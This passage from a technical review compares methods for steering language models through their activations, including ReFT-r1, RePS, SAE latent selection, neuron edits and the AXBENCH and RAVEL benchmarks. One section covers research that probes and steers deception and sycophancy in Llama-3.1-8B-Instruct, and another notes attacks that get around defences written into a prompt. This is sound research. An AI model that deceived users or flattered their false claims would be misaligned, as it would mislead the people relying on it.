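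ReFT-r1 stands for rank-1 representation fine-tuning. It learns a single vector $w$, which it uses both to read the concept and to write it. For a text with activations $h_1, h_2, \dots$, the reading at token $i$ is

$$a_i = \text{ReLU}(h_i \cdot w).$$

The method takes the $k$ largest readings in the text and averages them. That average sets the size of the push, which is the same at every token:

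$$h_i' = h_i + \Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{TopK}} a_j\Big)\, w$$

Training then adjusts $w$ to make a reply $y$ that contains the concept more likely under this edit, with a penalty on the readings outside the top $k$:

$$\min_w \; -\sum_t \log P\big(y_t \mid y_{<t},\ \text{prompt};\ h_i \leftarrow h_i'\big) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i \notin \text{TopK}} a_i$$

The vector $w$ has to do both jobs to lower the loss. If it doesn't register anywhere in a text about the concept, all the readings are zero, so the push is zero and the reply becomes no likelier. If it registers strongly but adding it doesn't help the model produce the reply, the likelihood doesn't improve either.

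The top-$k$ rule also helps with the coarse labels, which mark even the commas in a reply about the bridge as positive. In ReFT-r1, only a few tokens need high readings, and the penalty pushes the readings on the rest towards zero.

A comparison in AXBENCH suggests that the reading half of ReFT-r1 matters a good deal. Wu and colleagues also tested a plain trained steering vector, with no readings and no penalty, and it scored 0.026, the worst steering result in the table. This may be because they trained the vector at one strength and then rescaled it for the test, whereas ReFT-r1's training includes pushes of many sizes. Hewitt's constructed vectors show that behaviour at one strength can poorly predict behaviour at another. The reading term may also keep $w$ close to something the model computes on ordinary text, whereas optimising the output alone could move it almost anywhere.

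*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) introduces another remedy, RePS, which has no detection term and trains on preferences between outputs. Each training pair consists of a reply with the concept and a reply without it. The same vector is trained to make the model prefer the first reply when the edit promotes the concept and the second when the edit suppresses it. RePS steered consistently better than vectors trained with the standard objective of making the desired text more likely, and it also beat BiPO, an earlier preference-based method. The failure of AXBENCH's plain vector therefore seems to come from its particular training recipe, and is little evidence against training on outputs in general.

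### Does the design favour one side?

AXBENCH took its concepts from the machine-written descriptions of the SAEs' own latents. This favours the SAEs because each concept is supposed to have its own latent, whereas an independently written list would include concepts the dictionary had missed. But it also hurts them when a description is wrong, because the latent is then tested on something it never represented, while DiffMean and ReFT-r1 are trained on new texts written to fit the description. The jump from 0.695 to 0.917 in detection shows that such mismatches were common. The same change didn't improve steering, so mismatches can't be the main reason for the low steering score, at least if the latent that detects a concept best is a fair candidate for steering it.

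The descriptions are also often shallow, and tend to cover vocabulary, a topic or a pattern of grammar. The bag-of-words method, which counts words, identified the concepts with an AUROC of 0.914, almost as good as the best latents and only 0.03 below DiffMean. The benchmark therefore tests control over what a reply mentions or how it is phrased. It is much less informative about traits such as honesty, which have no distinctive vocabulary. Concepts that fit in a short phrase also suit prompting, since the phrase can go in the prompt.

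The results give little support to a more serious-looking objection, that some of the SAEs were trained on a different model from the one they steered. Wu and colleagues steered the instruction-tuned 2B model with SAEs trained on the base model, the version before instruction tuning. For the 9B model, they had SAEs trained on the instruction-tuned version. If the mismatch had badly impaired the SAEs, steering should have improved on the 9B model, but the average score was 0.164 on the 2B model and 0.166 on the 9B. Detection was worse on the 9B. This is only a rough check because the two models had different lists of concepts, but it makes it hard to attribute the overall result to the base-model SAEs.

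GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive training texts and the steering prompts, and it also graded the replies. ReFT-r1 and the fine-tuning methods learn to reproduce its writing, so they might benefit if it gives higher grades to its own style, while DiffMean and the SAE don't imitate any text. Such a bias could plausibly turn a 1 into a 2, but it is less likely to raise the score of a reply that gets a 0 for lacking the concept or ignoring the request. Zeros account for most of the gap between ReFT-r1 and the weaker methods.

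Finally, five replies are a small sample for choosing a strength. A direction that works over a wide range of strengths will still work if the strength is chosen poorly, but one that works only in a narrow range will often be tested outside it. AXBENCH scores therefore partly reflect how easy a vector is to tune, as well as whether it can be made to work.

### Larger models and harder behaviours

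The best evidence on larger models comes from the RePS experiments, which covered four sizes of Gemma models, some of them Gemma 3. RePS significantly narrowed the gap between vectors and prompting, but prompting was still better at adding a concept. Vectors had a clearer advantage in suppressing concepts. On the larger Gemma 3 models, RePS suppressed concepts better than the other two training objectives, and it withstood attacks that got around a defence written into the prompt. A user can persuade a model to ignore an instruction but cannot directly change an edit to its activations.

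These experiments provide little evidence about where SAE latents would rank on Gemma 3, because Google DeepMind released its Gemma 3 dictionaries only in December 2025, seven months after RePS appeared. The order of steering methods reported in AXBENCH is therefore best established for the models Wu and colleagues tested. The result that carries over most clearly to Gemma 3 is that prompting outperforms trained vectors.

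*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) tested whether the weakness of probes extends to other behaviours. It compared logistic-regression probes with differences of means on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for deception, awareness that a situation has high stakes, and sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false claim. Keyword counts would be of little use for some of these behaviours. In the training pairs for deception, the model is given the same unfinished fact twice, once after a system prompt that calls the model honest and once after one that calls it deceptive. The probe receives only the activations on the fact, where the words are identical.

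Bajwa and Poesio also scaled the directions to make their strengths comparable, since a longer direction changes activations more at the same setting. After scaling, a strength of 1 moved the average activation without the behaviour exactly onto the average with it. They then tried strengths from −2 to 2.

For deception and high stakes, logistic regression detected best and the difference of means steered best, as in AXBENCH. Studies of truthfulness had found the same division since 2023. For sycophancy, the result reversed. Bajwa and Poesio attribute the reversal partly to the data. In the sycophancy pairs, a user who claims to be a professor states a belief, for example that Bishkek is in Germany, and one reply agrees while the other doesn't. The two replies contain different words, unlike those in the deception pairs. This can't be the whole explanation, because the high-stakes pairs also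 differ in wording and their result didn't reverse.

The best layer for steering could also come well before the best layer for detection, so a researcher who steers at the layer with the most accurate probe may be testing the vector in the wrong one. The answer can also depend on what counts as steering. Bajwa and Poesio measured both whether an edit changed the model's perception of a situation and whether it brought out the behaviour, and the two measures sometimes contradicted each other. It is reasonable to assume by default that the AXBENCH finding that probes steer poorly holds for a new concept, but someone with labelled data can try both directions with little extra work.

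### Steering with the model's own neurons

SAEs became popular because single neurons seemed to mix too many concepts to be useful. Several results from 2026 reopen the question of whether single neurons are usable, and are also relevant to how much of a vector's steering power comes from the training that produced it.

In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) steer a model by changing a small set of neurons spread over many layers. A neuron here is one entry in the output of an attention head, the part of a transformer layer that moves information between tokens. The method computes a difference of means for each neuron, then uses gradients to estimate which of these differences would do most to produce the right output. It keeps the top few and repeatedly revises the set and the size of each change.

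The revision is necessary because the first estimate is unreliable. Ernst and colleagues examined the 16 neurons with the largest predicted effect on translating English words into French in Llama 3.2. Changing some of them individually lowered the score of the correct word, and the best strength for one neuron differed from that for its partner.

On six tasks such as naming a country's capital, Llama 3.2 got 2% right with no examples in the prompt. Changing 64 neurons raised this to 89%. Using a function vector, a supervised vector made by averaging the outputs of attention heads that matter for such tasks, raised it to 57% at its best layer. On Qwen 3, changing 64 neurons gave 87% accuracy and the function vector gave 33%.

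Ernst and colleagues also ran the method on AXBENCH, with 500 concepts for each Gemma 2 model. When they changed as many neurons as the residual stream has entries (2,304 or 3,584), it scored about as well as recent methods that edit the whole activation, and cutting the number to 1,024 lowered the score only slightly. Smaller sets steered less well, though 64 neurons still matched the older dense baselines. The sets overlapped heavily. Among 150 concepts that the 9B model expressed well when 256 neurons were changed, 81 neurons appeared in more than 80% of the sets. The concepts ranged from grammatical patterns to topics, so these neurons probably help bring a concept into the text whatever it is. Part of a steering edit's strength may therefore have little to do with the particular concept.

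That method still needs labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap, working in the Anthropic Fellows Program, used neither labels nor training. They took neurons in the feed-forward layers of open-weight models and used each neuron's fixed output vector as a steering vector. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neuron using the passages that activate each one most strongly, its automated description, and a readout of what it contributes to the model's output. Labels helped more with detection than with steering. The resulting vectors steered about as well as trained methods, but as detectors of harmful text, the neurons usually did less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, though they generally beat searches by keyword or similarity.

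Neurons may work this well because their outputs are cleaner than their inputs. A companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Neurons' outputs also kept roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) had already reported that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE latents.

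One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows why the readout of outputs matters. It adds the word "John" for prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its automated description doesn't mention John, so a search of descriptions would miss it. Someone who found it could still push the wrong way, because the neuron adds "John" when its activation is negative. The vector to use is therefore the negative of the one stored in the weights.

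Most of the strong methods also take outputs into account. ReFT-r1, RePS and the method of Ernst and colleagues all adjust their edits based on what the model then produces, and Shone and Dunlap chose neurons partly by what they write. DiffMean, the probe and both SAE variants in AXBENCH took their directions from activations alone, and all four scored below 0.25. The researchers optimised AXBENCH's plain trained vector for the output, but it still came last. A direction's effect on the output seems to predict control better than whether the direction came from labels or a dictionary, provided the effect holds at the strength the researcher will use.

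## How much depends on choosing the right dictionary feature?

Training fixes the direction of every SAE latent, so someone who wants stronger steering has to pick a different latent. People usually choose one that detects the concept, but steering requires one that makes the model write about it.

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) give an example from Gemma-2-9B, which assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after the words "In Turkey, people commonly speak". They ranked latents by how closely each one's activation tracked the model's answers to such prompts. Zeroing the top-ranked latent hardly changed the probability. Zeroing the 23rd-ranked latent raised it to 0.403, although this edit was only a quarter as large. They picked the example after their main analysis, so it doesn't show how often a lower-ranked latent has the larger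 effect.

A feature can predict a model's output without affecting it. Suppose two coordinates of an activation always have the same value, and the later layers use only the second. The first coordinate then predicts the output perfectly, but changing it doesn't affect the output. Observing the model on ordinary text can't reveal this, because the two coordinates always change together.

Guo and colleagues turn this into a general proof. Let $F(h)$ be the model's score for an answer, let $h_1$ be one of the activations that some collection of text produces, and let $\zeta$ be a direction perpendicular to every difference between those activations. Now define a second function:

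$$F_\zeta(h) = F(h) + \zeta \cdot (h - h_1)$$

The two functions agree on all the text, so any score based only on activations and outputs is the same for both. But adding a vector $v$ to an activation changes them by amounts that differ by $\zeta \cdot v$, so $v$ could make the answer more likely under one and less likely under the other. Such scores therefore can't guarantee an effect, though this doesn't mean they are usually misleading. A researcher who has the model can measure the effect by making the edit.

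### Input scores and output scores

Arad and colleagues measure separately what a latent detects and what it writes. Both of their scores start from $\ell$, the 20 tokens that the logit lens lists first for the latent's decoder direction. For the input score, they take between 20 and 100 passages that activate the latent strongly and collect the most activating token from each in a set $T$. The score is the share of these tokens that also appear in $\ell$:

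$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

For the output score, they run the model on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and raise the latent's activation by ten times the largest activation of any latent on that prompt. They then find the token in $\ell$ that ranks highest among the model's predictions. If $r$ is its rank, $p$ its probability and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary, then

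$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{original}}$$

For a token near the top of the ranking, the factor in brackets is close to 1, so the output score is roughly the probability the steered model gives to one of the latent's own words. Computing it takes about six seconds per latent on one GPU and requires no examples of the concept.

A latent in layer 8 of Gemma 2 has an input score of 0.822 and an output score of about five in a million. It responds to the word "primary", and the logit lens also lists forms of "primary". Steering with it at medium strength turned "She saw a" into a sentence about a teacher. At high strength, the model kept repeating "school". The latent seems to record that the word just read was "primary", so the model continues as it would after that word.

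The "hair" latent, in layer 22, is the opposite case, with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.808. At a well-chosen strength, the model wrote about a girl with messy hair in a crowd, but at a higher strength it wrote only "hair".

Arad and colleagues sampled 100 latents from every layer of the 2B and 9B models. In the first half of each model, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. Both scores were low in the middle layers. In the last third, output scores rose while input scores fell to nearly zero. Few latents scored highly on both, and those that did often produced a word that commonly appears with the one they detected. For instance, amplifying a "contact" latent filled the text with "lenses".

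To test the output score, the team counted how many of a latent's 20 tokens appeared in short steered continuations. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 across all latents and 1.1 to 1.4 among those with output scores of at least 0.9. Discarding latents at random gave no such improvement. The test is partly circular because the score and the count use the same list of tokens. The score also comes from a single prompt, while *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier findings that a steering edit's effect can vary between inputs and is sometimes the opposite of what was intended.

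### Does filtering close the gap with supervised vectors?

AXBENCH is a less circular test because its concepts come from the latents' descriptions. Arad and colleagues reran the benchmark's SAE method on the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B and removed latents whose output scores fell below various thresholds.

| Lowest output score kept | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
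| 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The strictest filter nearly doubled the score at layer 20 and raised it by about a fifth at layer 31. Arad and colleagues report a nearly threefold improvement, but they are comparing their filtered latents with AXBENCH's original scores of 0.191 and 0.140. Their unfiltered latents already scored well above AXBENCH's. Arad and colleagues suggest that different user requests or an unstable grader might explain this difference. They graded with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whereas AXBENCH used GPT-4o-mini.

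The order of averaging may matter more. AXBENCH takes the harmonic mean of the three grades for each reply, then averages over replies. Arad and colleagues first average each grade over a concept's five test replies, then take the harmonic mean. Suppose one of two fluent replies contains the concept but ignores the request, and the other follows the request but lacks the concept. Under AXBENCH's rule, both replies score 0, so the average is 0. Averaging the grades first gives 1, 1 and 2, whose harmonic mean is 1.2. This order can never produce a lower score than AXBENCH's and often produces a higher one. The filtered scores therefore can't be fairly compared with AXBENCH's figures for ReFT-r1 (0.630 and 0.401) or the difference of means (0.322 and 0.158). This doesn't affect the comparison between filtered and unfiltered latents.

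Filtering also changes which concepts are tested. Each AXBENCH concept belongs to one latent, so the filter removes the concept along with the latent instead of looking for a better latent for it. The surviving latents strongly promote particular words, and concepts tied to particular words are probably easier for every method. A fair comparison would rerun the supervised methods on the surviving concepts, but Arad and colleagues copied those methods' scores on the full lists. They also don't report how many concepts survived. Layer 20 is about halfway through the model, where output scores are usually low, so the jump to 0.546 may come from a small group of latents.

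The output score seems to identify latents that steer well. This is useful to someone who has several candidate latents for a concept or is free to choose the concept. It doesn't show that SAEs match supervised vectors on a concept chosen in advance.

### Choosing latents with tags

Jørgensen and Hansen replace the machine-written descriptions with tags that people chose. Their procedure has five steps:

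1. They run Gemma-2-9B on posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law, and treat the users' tags as labels.
2. For each latent, they compute the share of a post's tokens on which it is active. If the share exceeds a cutoff $\tau$, the latent counts as predicting the tag.
3. They score every pairing of a latent with a tag, using the best cutoff between 0.05 and 0.95.
4. They drop tags with too few posts (the threshold is 50) and latents with output scores below 0.001, then keep the 50 best pairs.
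5. For each remaining pair, they steer the model on 20 requests at 20 strengths. They repeatedly choose the best strength on 15 requests and score it on the other five.

The score in the third step is a calibrated version of F1, a standard measure that penalises both false alarms and misses:

$$F1^c = \max_\tau \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + \dfrac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}\,FP + FN}$$

$TP$ is the number of tagged posts that the latent picks out, $FP$ the number of untagged posts it picks out, and $FN$ the number of tagged posts it misses. $\pi$ is the share of posts with the tag, and $\pi_0$ is a constant that makes scores comparable between common and rare tags. Jørgensen and Hansen set $\pi_0$ to 0.001.

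If 1% of posts have a tag, such as 100 posts tagged "baseball" among 10,000, calibration counts each false alarm about ten times. A latent that picks out 60 of the tagged posts and 10 others has an ordinary F1 of 0.71, and one that picks out 50 tagged posts and no others has 0.67. After calibration, the first falls to 0.46 and the second stays at 0.67, so the more selective latent scores higher.

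On several forums, the chosen latents scored about as well as LoRA had in AXBENCH, but still below prompting. In one of the better results, a model steered with an "alcohol" latent was asked how to say "good evening" in French. It answered "Bonsoir" and then warned about excessive drinking, which earned 1.5 out of 2. The grader sometimes missed an obvious concept. For example, it gave 0 for ornithology to a biography that described Walt Disney as a mousey-looking bird among finches and sparrows.

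The tags seem to be easier concepts than AXBENCH's descriptions. Prompting's score also rose, even though prompting doesn't use latents, and Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that the model understands simple labels better. LoRA might also have improved if they had trained it on the tags, but its score comes from AXBENCH's original concepts, so the claim of near parity with LoRA is weak.

There is better evidence that selection helped. The gap between steering and prompting mostly closed for the selected latents when graded on the concept's presence, even though both methods received the same tags. The gap remained for 100 random latents with their original descriptions. These scored about as low as the SAE latents in AXBENCH, so a more lenient test can't explain the improvement. The selected latents also steered better than the random ones when both kept their original descriptions, so the new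 descriptions don't account for the whole gain.

The output score contributed little to this, which seems to conflict with the results of Arad and colleagues. The difference may be due to the threshold Jørgensen and Hansen used, 0.001. At that threshold, Arad and colleagues' filter also had modest effects, raising the result at layer 31 only from 0.387 to 0.415.

It is more puzzling that Wu and colleagues had already used labels to choose latents and steering did not improve. But they had to find a latent for each of 500 given concepts, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs out of all combinations. If the dictionary has no good latent for a tag, their procedure drops the tag. It therefore finds concepts that the dictionary can steer, which may not include the one someone needs. A difference of means gives a vector for any concept with examples.

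When tags are used to choose the latent, only the direction is learned without supervision. The choices of concept and latent both depend on labels, and choosing the strength takes 400 graded replies per pair. AXBENCH's supervised vectors each needed 144 labelled texts, plus graded replies to set the strength, so the tag method doesn't obviously save labelling effort. The output score needs no labels, but someone still has to connect the latent to a concept.

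All the positive results in both studies come from Gemma 2. Jørgensen and Hansen also tried Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a public set of SAEs and could not steer it well.

### Can anyone predict which latents will steer?

Running a model at many strengths for thousands of latents is slow, so several groups have looked for faster ways to predict the effects of steering. Guo and colleagues apply the small-push approximation that Duan uses for later latents to the model's answer, then average over prompts. This takes only one backward pass per prompt, to compute the gradient of the output.

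Guo and colleagues tested the estimate on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, with tasks such as recalling capitals and doing simple sums. When zeroing a latent had any effect, the estimate got the direction of the change right in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for predictions from a linear probe. The probe did worse than random guessing, which would get about half right, partly because they counted a prediction of no change as wrong. The probe read only the last token, and on three of the four models it predicted almost no change for about a third of the selected latents, nearly all of which were never active at that token.

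The gradient estimate remained useful for steering at a latent's maximum observed activation. At five times that level, it was off by more than half for most latents. The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration used ten times the maximum, where a gradient estimate would be unreliable. An output score measured under strong steering may work better there, because it comes from running the edited model.

A latent's interpretability may also predict how well it steers. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability by how well a language model could use a latent's description to predict which passages activate it, and measured steering with AXBENCH's method. The rank correlation between the two was 0.298, so the more interpretable SAE steered better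 in about 65% of pairs. The correlation was strongest in the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and disappeared in those with several hundred active latents per token. Jørgensen and Hansen found that sparsity itself made little difference to steering.

These correlations compare whole dictionaries, so they don't show whether the more interpretable latents within one dictionary steer better. A weak link between interpretability and steering is still to be expected, because the interpretability measure only tests descriptions of what activates a latent.

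Wang and colleagues then selected latents by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its next token. For the $k$ likeliest tokens, with probabilities $p_j$, they compute

$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \log p_j$$

before and after the edit, and favour latents with a large change in either direction. Unlike the output score, this measure takes no account of which words become likelier. On Gemma-2-9B, steering rose from 0.142 without selection to 0.255 with the output score and 0.289 with the new measure. On Qwen-2.5-3B, the figures were 0.171, 0.292 and 0.399.

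Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 52.52% over the output score, but their scores for the three models correspond to gains of 41%, 37% and 13%. They also divided the ranked latents into tiers, tested the tiers and kept the best one for each SAE, so some of the gain may come from choosing the tier after seeing the results. Discarding a latent also discards its concept, as with the filter on AXBENCH.

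After selection, interpretability no longer predicted how much an SAE improved (the correlation was −0.07, with a confidence interval that includes zero). This is only weak evidence that interpretability doesn't matter for effective latents, because improvement was measured as the percentage gain over the same SAE's earlier score, and an SAE that already steers well has less room to gain.

### Using a latent's neighbours

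An SAE may split one concept among several latents with similar directions, and choosing one of them then gives only part of the concept. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, studied methods that steer with a hundred or more latents at once, chosen by how differently they respond to positive and negative examples. In one test, they kept the top 50 latents and drew another 50 at random from the next 100. Some of these sets beat the top 100.

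They also found that a few low-ranked latents pointed in nearly the same direction as a linear probe for the desired behaviour, which suggested that the rankings were missing useful latents. Their method starts with the highest-ranked latents and adds those with the most similar decoder directions, giving less weight to less similar ones. It doesn't use the probe to choose latents.

Liu and colleagues tried this with four ranking methods on Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-2B. The tasks were reducing toxic language, changing sentiment, and handling conflicts between a supplied text and the model's own knowledge. All 24 success rates improved, 19 of them by less than two percentage points. The largest gain was on toxic language with Llama, from 80.8% to 85.3%, compared with 67.9% for an ordinary difference of means in the same test. On knowledge conflicts with Gemma, the difference of means still scored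 slightly higher than the best SAE method, 60.3% to 60.1%.

Latents with similar directions don't always have similar descriptions. A latent for frustration and anger was given a neighbour for profanity, with a cosine similarity of 0.20. A latent for differing values in relationships was given a neighbour for programming errors, with a higher similarity of 0.44. Either the descriptions are poor or some neighbours have little to do with the task.

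Neighbours may also affect how much steering strength a latent needs. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, measured the smallest strength at which steering with a latent raised a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. They compared this with the latent's average cosine similarity to its 50 nearest neighbours, which can be computed from the decoder's weights alone. In layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, latents more similar to their neighbours tended to need less strength, with a rank correlation of −0.546.

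If two decoder directions have cosine similarity $c$, adding $\alpha$ times one also pushes by $\alpha c$ along the other. The suggested mechanism is that this extra push helps when neighbours promote the same behaviour. In that layer, the neighbours of easily steered latents were about 3.4 times as closely aligned with the average refusal direction as those of hard-to-steer latents. Crowding may therefore be less useful for a behaviour that the neighbours don't share, and it could make an edit less precise. Khan and colleagues didn't measure side effects, which Duan's method tries to predict.

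Decoder geometry is a limited practical guide. It ranked latents but hardly predicted the strength they needed. The correlation weakened near the output of the 2B model and was only −0.266 at best on Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen3-8B the relationship had the opposite sign, and it disappeared among the latents that reached the threshold. The experiments also covered only refusal, and only latents that had already passed an output test. For now, decoder geometry might help someone decide which promising latents to try first.

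### Names that hold only at some strengths

Even a latent that passes an output test at one strength can have a different effect at another. Hewitt deliberately built vectors with this property, which didn't show whether ordinary SAE directions have it. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) tested for it in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* by varying both the steering strength and the set of latents they steered.

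One latent in Qwen3-1.7B responds most strongly to disclaimers such as "I don't have personal thoughts". The model was asked questions about its identity with the latent's direction added at five strengths. For scale, activations in the latent's layer have an average length of about 1,577.

| Strength | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

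Amplifying the latent removed the disclaimers, which should not have happened if the latent simply produced them. At +500 the model instead wrote in the voice of a contemplative philosopher. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the latent's name describes a range of activation, not its causal effect.

The poor quality of the steered text weakens this example. At +500, only 12 of 96 replies were free of repeated phrases and had a normally varied vocabulary, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. The steered replies still passed the usual checks for very short replies and repeated words or characters, so those checks could miss the same problem in other steering studies.

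A disclaimer latent in Gemma-2-2B gave cleaner text. Subtracting its direction at strength 200 reduced the share of replies with disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1% and raised the share in which the model spoke as "we" from 5.6% to 100%. Nearly 89% of the replies passed the stricter quality check. But suppressing a disclaimer latent would be expected to reduce disclaimers. Only the switch to "we" is surprising, so neither example is both coherent and clearly contrary to the latent's name. A search through the 50 top-ranked Qwen latents found no further coherent switch. Most of the text was already losing coherence at the strengths where its style changed, so the search is weak evidence about how common such switches are.

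Testing latents one at a time can also miss their combined effects. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested three Qwen latents, named for philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. Subtracting any one of them at strength 500 left a tomato soup recipe intact. Subtracting all three could leave the layout of a recipe filled with meaningless codes, such as "Tomato Vc. 100+". These codes appeared in 7 of 72 replies across six prompts, compared with 6 of 2,400 when the team pushed along random directions by about the same amount. Five other sets of three latents produced no such codes in 360 replies, although they damaged the text in other ways. Seven replies are few, and four came from the recipe prompt, but nothing in the three latents' names suggests a role in writing recipes.

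## Which changes one attribute and leaves related ones alone?

An edit that makes a model place Paris in Japan shouldn't also make it answer that Parisians speak Japanese. AXBENCH can't detect such side effects, because its grader checks only whether a reply is fluent, addresses the request and includes the concept. To measure precision, researchers edit the model to change one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, then ask it about that attribute and related ones.

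### How RAVEL measures precision

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of this kind. It covers five types of entity, including cities, Nobel laureates and verbs, each with at least four attributes. A city's attributes are its country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude.

To change the country a model associates with Paris, a researcher uses activation patching. At the city name's last token, they replace the part of the activation that should encode the country with the same part of the activation for Tokyo. The edit has worked if the model now completes "Paris is in the country of" with "Japan", and it has left the language alone if the model still completes "People in Paris speak" with "French".

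The cause score is the share of edits after which the target attribute takes Tokyo's value. The isolation score is the share of questions about other attributes that the model still answers as it should for Paris. The overall score is their average:

$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso})$$

An edit that does nothing has an isolation score of 100% and a cause score near zero, so it gets about 50% overall. An edit that changed every attribute of Paris to Tokyo's would also get about 50%. A score near 50% is therefore little evidence that a method has separated one attribute from the others.

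### Learning a subspace from the effects of edits

Researchers usually compare other methods with distributed alignment search (DAS), a supervised method that learns from what an edit does to the model's answer. DAS starts with $k$ random directions at right angles to one another, which form the columns of a matrix $Q$. If $h$ is the activation for Paris and $h^*$ the one for Tokyo, the edit is

$$h' = h + QQ^{\top}(h^* - h)$$

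Multiplying by $QQ^{\top}$ keeps only the part of the difference that lies along the chosen directions. With $k = 1$, this is the same as copying the component along a single concept vector. Training runs the model on $h'$ and adjusts $Q$ by gradient descent to make the right answer, "Japan", more likely.

Ordinary DAS optimises only the cause score. Huang and colleagues added examples in which the answer should stay the same and called the result multi-task DAS. They compared both versions with other methods on Llama-2-7B. The table shows the scores as percentages. In it, a neuron is a single entry of the activation, and the adversarial probe is a subspace trained so that removing it stops a linear classifier from recovering the attribute.

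| Method | Unseen entities | Unseen prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| SAE latents | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Selected neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The SAE did no better than an edit that does nothing. It may have been at a disadvantage, because Huang and colleagues chose its latents with a linear classifier, which favors latents that detect the attribute. Their edits also passed through the SAE's imperfect reconstruction of the activation.

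Training on labels alone added little precision. The adversarial probe was trained on the correct value of each attribute, but it scored almost the same as the SAE on unseen entities. Training on the effects of edits helped more, especially when unwanted effects were penalised. With ordinary DAS, copying the directions for a city's continent also changed its time zone 62% of the time. Multi-task DAS, which adds that penalty, made such changes much rarer.

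None of the five supervised methods could cleanly separate country from language, or latitude from longitude, although language could be separated from continent. Changing the country of Paris while keeping its language is therefore one of the hardest edits in the benchmark, at least in Llama-2-7B. This may be because of how the model stores these facts, in which case a better dictionary wouldn't help.

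### Country against continent in GPT-2

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, used a better method for choosing SAE latents. They trained a mask, a set of on-off switches, to find the latents whose values should be copied from one city to another. Like DAS, the mask was trained on the effects of the edits, but it could only select from existing latents.

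The experiment tested four public SAEs for GPT-2 Small: a TopK one from OpenAI, a standard one by Joseph Bloom, and two from Apollo Research. Apollo trained both of its SAEs partly to preserve the model's output, and one also to preserve activations in later layers. The task was to change a city's country without changing its continent, or the reverse. Because GPT-2 Small is poor at geography, the prompts included five solved examples, and only 40 cities remained after filtering. The table gives the overall score for changing the country, then for changing the continent.

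| Features | Layer 1 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94, 96 | 94, 96 |
| Neurons | 71, 72 | 73, 72 |
| OpenAI SAE | 73, 73 | 70, 70 |
| Apollo SAE (output and later layers) | 59, 57 | 44, 40 |
| Apollo SAE (output only) | 54, 52 | 44, 39 |
| Bloom SAE | 43, 45 | 64, 62 |

Only the OpenAI SAE matched the neurons, and the neurons themselves were poor at changing one attribute while leaving the other alone. To change the country at layer 1, the neuron mask copied 89% of the entries. The country changed correctly in 96% of cases, but the continent stayed correct in only 46%. To change the continent, the mask copied 12% of the entries. The country stayed correct in 97% of cases, but the continent changed correctly in only 48%.

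An edit that copies almost everything or almost nothing could produce this pattern, because some pairs of cities share a continent and count as correct either way. The OpenAI SAE's results were nearly the same, at 95% and 51% for the country edit and 97% and 49% for the continent edit. Neither set of features seems to have separated the two attributes much. DAS got both right more than 90% of the time, so GPT-2 Small holds the two attributes in separable subspaces.

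Poor reconstruction explains some of the low scores. When the Bloom SAE's layer-1 reconstructions replaced the real activations, the model answered only about half of the questions correctly, even without an edit. But poor reconstruction can't explain why the OpenAI SAE scored lower than DAS, since the model still answered 95% of the questions correctly with that SAE's reconstructions.

But the DAS scores may overstate how well the method works. Chaudhary and Geiger paired the 40 cities to make 1,600 edits for each attribute and split the edits randomly into training and test sets, so most test edits were new pairings of cities that also appeared in training. On the unseen entities in Llama-2-7B, DAS beat the SAE by only about eight points.

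### A dictionary built from labels

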